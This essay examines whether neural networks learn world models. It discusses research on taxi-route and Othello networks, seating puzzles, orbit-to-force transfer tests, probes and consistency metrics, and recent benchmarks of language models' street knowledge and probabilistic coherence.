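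The last test simulated detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns at random reduced the share of valid routes produced by the shortest-route network from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. The shortest-route network's training data contained no routes with wrong turns, so the drop shows how much it relied on sequences like those it was trained on. The random-walk network had a mediocre compression score, but its success here is hard to explain unless it tracked the car's location.

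### Othello and seating puzzles

The two original Othello networks also differ on these metrics. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Human openings contain information about how the players play, which could justify different predictions for the same position, but not illegal moves. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's.

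Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Here a state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined the full arrangement. But when two lists of statements allowed the same arrangements, its answers about which further statements were possible often differed between the lists. Its compression score was 0.21, and the highest of any model was 0.53. A pair of lists failed if the model's answers differed on any of five further statements, so GPT-4's score corresponds to differing answers on about 27% of them, if the errors were independent. A far lower rate of contradiction is enough to explain the random-walk network's score.

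### From orbits to forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a network applies a world model when it learns a new task. They compare this with the history of astronomy, in which Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the orbits and applied to other problems.

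The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its *R*<sup>2</sup> on new systems was above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

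In a larger version, the network learned the strength of the force from about 9,000 simulated systems. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions for other systems. The correct formula is

*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The search found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was close to this one. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

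Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this. Three of the five, including the one above, vary by less than a factor of two whatever the inputs, but in the simulated systems, differences in distance alone make the real force vary by a factor of thousands. The search more likely found no law in the predictions.

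### What the transfer test assumes

A small set of examples is compatible with countless functions, so anything that learns from examples has to favour some over others. This preference is called an inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues assume that a network with a Newtonian world model will favour functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of masses, relative positions and velocities. To test whether the network did, they trained copies of it on 100 small sets of examples, each based on a different simple function of that state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

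This could happen even if the network had a world model, because further training on a few examples might not use it. Another complication is that a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but also needs more force to move it. The force does depend on the planet's mass, so the orbit alone can't determine the force. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the forces in the first test and providing two true values for each new system in the second. They also got similar results for pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses can be inferred from the motion of both bodies.

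Their Othello results are more favourable to the network than their conclusion suggests. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 examples at a time. A transformer already trained on Othello was no better than a new one at giving the same label to different histories of the same board, and worse at distinguishing different boards. But a network that encodes a board square by square should treat nearly identical boards alike, which lowers its score for distinguishing them. Because the labels are random, similarities between boards don't help the network predict a board's label.

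The earlier training clearly helped on more natural tasks. The transformer with that training identified which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without it. It also did better on two other questions about the arrangement of discs.

Vafa and colleagues found that trained networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. They suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to determine those moves. This would be a coarser world model, like a homomorphism that merges boards. However, two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves one turn later. A transformer can still tell them apart at that point because it has the whole list of moves at every step, and doesn't have to work out the next board from the merged one.

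The orbit network, too, might have learned a different model from the one the researchers looked for. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only 0.86.

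Liu and colleagues trained new networks directly on the coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions, which made the predictions more stable. When a network could use 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, probes recovered the force better than the dimensions. Liu and colleagues describe the network that used 100 positions as having a Keplerian world model and the one that used two as having a Newtonian world model.

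The evidence for the Newtonian model is weaker than it looks. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration is roughly

(*r*<sub>next</sub> − 2*r*<sub>now</sub> + *r*<sub>previous</sub>) / Δ*t*<sup>2</sup>,

where each *r* is a position. This is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its output, so accurate prediction nearly guarantees that a probe can find the force. The ellipses are more interesting because no weighted sum of positions gives the dimensions of an orbit. They are also a compact and accurate description of how planets move. A network that encodes them could have a world model of orbits without having one of forces. These are different networks from the original, though, so they don't show that the original one encoded ellipses.

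### Perfect behaviour without a model

Li and colleagues define a world model in terms of internal states, and they reject the assumption that perfect performance requires one. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the list of moves in a table. They think it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. The program would still pass both of Vafa and colleagues' behavioural metrics.

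This shows that a model can behave consistently without an internal state that tracks the world, but the example works only because the game is tiny. In Manhattan, each intersection has about two exits on average, so there are roughly 10<sup>16</sup> routes of 50 turns from a typical starting point. No network could store them all. A table organised by location would be much smaller, but to use it the network would first have to compute the location from the turns. Consistent behaviour in a large domain is therefore good evidence of an internal state that tracks the world, though not proof.

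A model can also fail at a task when its internal state is intact. *Few-shot* tasks on word grids already suggested this, and *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* describes an even simpler case. Four open models had to continue a random walk on a grid of words. They usually chose a valid next word if the walk appeared as part of their own response, but struggled if it appeared in the user's message. The activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases. From behaviour alone, one might have concluded that the models had no representation of the grid when the walk came from the user.

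### A wrong map or no map

Someone could argue that a network with false streets has an inaccurate map of Manhattan, much as Thomson had an inaccurate model of the atom. Li and colleagues' definition is compatible with this because it allows approximate matches. Heuristics, or rules of thumb that work in limited circumstances, may account for the rest of the network's behaviour.

Melanie Mitchell is more sceptical in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She compares the local rules in the Othello network to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. She expects such a network to adapt poorly to a ten-by-ten board, and concludes that there is no strong evidence yet that language models have abstract world models. But Ptolemy's system was a model of the planets, so the comparison better supports the view that the network has a clumsy world model than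 the view that it has none.

The appeal to inaccurate maps isn't a direct reply to a failure of compression. Compression measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a network with a consistently wrong map can pass the test. For example, a network that treated the five-storey building as having six storeys would accept UUU after both UU and UUUD. Both answers would be wrong, but the pair would score 1.

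A network can also fail the test because it misrepresents its position on a good map. Suppose again that it accepts UUU after UUUD but rejects it after UU. If a probe decodes floor 2 after UUUD and floor 3 after UU, the network has encoded the wrong floor after UUUD, but its prediction is correct for that floor. If the probe decodes floor 3 after both, something other than the encoded floor must be affecting the predictions. An intervention could help confirm the first explanation. If that explanation is right, correcting the encoded floor after UUUD should make the network reject UUU.

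Researchers could sort the taxi networks' failures in the same way. A probe that is 99% accurate would decode about 15 of the 1,500 locations in our earlier calculation wrongly. If those errors were the network's own mistakes, they could account for many failed pairs. Vafa and colleagues don't report whether the decoded locations differed when the predicted routes did, so we can't tell from their results how many failures came from such mistakes.

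### Good maps of small areas

A network might also represent parts of a domain accurately but in ways that don't fit together, like a street atlas in which each page is correct but the roads don't meet at the edges. A driver could use the atlas for short trips but get lost on long ones.

The random-walk network shows some signs of this. Its compression score was perfect when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after two histories, and contradictions appeared only in longer continuations. But a single map with small errors could produce the same pattern, since the errors could accumulate over a long route. Researchers could test between these explanations by comparing continuations of equal length, some within one district and some crossing into another. If the network had separate maps, most contradictions should occur at the crossings.

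Li and colleagues speculate that local world models like these are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A network could then have a world model of each district without one of Manhattan as a whole. Attributing local models to the network is informative only if researchers can identify the districts independently of its mistakes. Otherwise, they could divide the city into pieces small enough to make any network look accurate.

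### When "misrepresents" loses its content

Calling a state a misrepresentation is useful if it explains several errors. If the network has encoded floor 2 when the lift is on floor 3, it should accept UUU and reject DD. A single mistake explains both predictions, and correcting it should change both. But if we can explain one prediction only by supposing that the network encoded floor 2, and another only by supposing that it encoded floor 5, we have only redescribed its behaviour.

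The percentage of correct answers isn't enough to distinguish a network that misrepresents something from one that doesn't represent it at all. A network that always encodes the floor as one too low is never right, but its errors follow a pattern, so we can predict what it will do. Another network might encode the correct floor 60% of the time and a random one otherwise. We can still say that it misrepresents the floor in the other cases, provided its later predictions follow from the encoded floor. But if the supposed floor code is no more closely related to the real floor than a random number is, and changing it has no systematic effect, the network doesn't represent the floor, even incorrectly.

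We also need a reason to say that the code is about floors. The cases the network gets right could provide one, together with the way the lift's movements shaped its training. If errors become so frequent that a shuffled list of floors fits the code just as well, the correct cases no longer help to identify the code's target.

By this standard, the shortest-route network probably misrepresents locations in Manhattan at least some of the time. A probe decodes the right intersection in 91% of cases, which suggests that the network represents location and can therefore represent it wrongly, although no intervention has shown that the network uses the information the probe decodes. The orbit network's force predictions are a much weaker case of misrepresentation. The steady-state model of the universe was false, but it had definite implications that observations could contradict. Nobody has found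 a definite law of gravity, even a wrong one, that explains the orbit network's predictions, so it seems better to say that the network has no model of gravitational force that the further training could use.

### Tests on newer models

The inconsistency in Manhattan depends partly on the training method. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict several tokens ahead. On artificial street maps, this made the activations for different routes more alike when the routes shared a next position and a destination. But it could also create false connections. In a small example with the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, training on two steps at once strengthened a link from A to D that never appeared in the data. They reduced this problem by also training the network's predicted future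 activations to match the ones it later computed. They report that on the Manhattan data, this led the network to produce more legal routes and made it more robust to disturbances.

These are small, specialised networks. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues also briefly tested three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on planetary forces. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these values were forces, and had to predict the other values. The predictions were mostly poor. Newton's law is in countless texts and such models can state it when asked, so their failure shows that they didn't recognise when to apply it.

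Some researchers still interpret errors as signs that a world model is missing. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reports that language models take invalid actions and make mistakes in tracking the state when they plan. It says these errors are consistent with the models having no internal state that they keep updating, but warns against generalising from one controlled setting. The errors are equally consistent with a state that the model updates wrongly or fails to use. Reasoning models can also keep a record in the text they write before answering. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, the strongest reasoning models had some success applying new rules to grids of words, but weren't reliable.

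The test in *Latent Coherence* (October 2026) is more like the compression metric. It checks whether models' probability judgments obey the law of total probability. If a model gives snow a 50% chance, and gives a train an 80% chance of being late with snow and a 20% chance without it, it should give the train a 50% chance of being late overall. Across seven frontier models, coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and was a sign that the answer was wrong. This pattern fits world models with gaps or mistakes in particular areas better than it fits a general lack of world models, although a model could also be incoherent because it reasons badly from an accurate picture of the situation.

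Current models also still recall the details of real streets poorly. In *LimoBench* (2026), which tests models on street-level questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without map tools, at 12.0%. More reasoning raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.3%. These scores measure knowledge of streets, not consistency, so they can't replace the compression test. To run that test on a current model, researchers could describe two routes to the same corner and ask which turns are possible from there. Doing this with and without a street map in the prompt would help separate ignorance of the streets from a failure to track the car's position.
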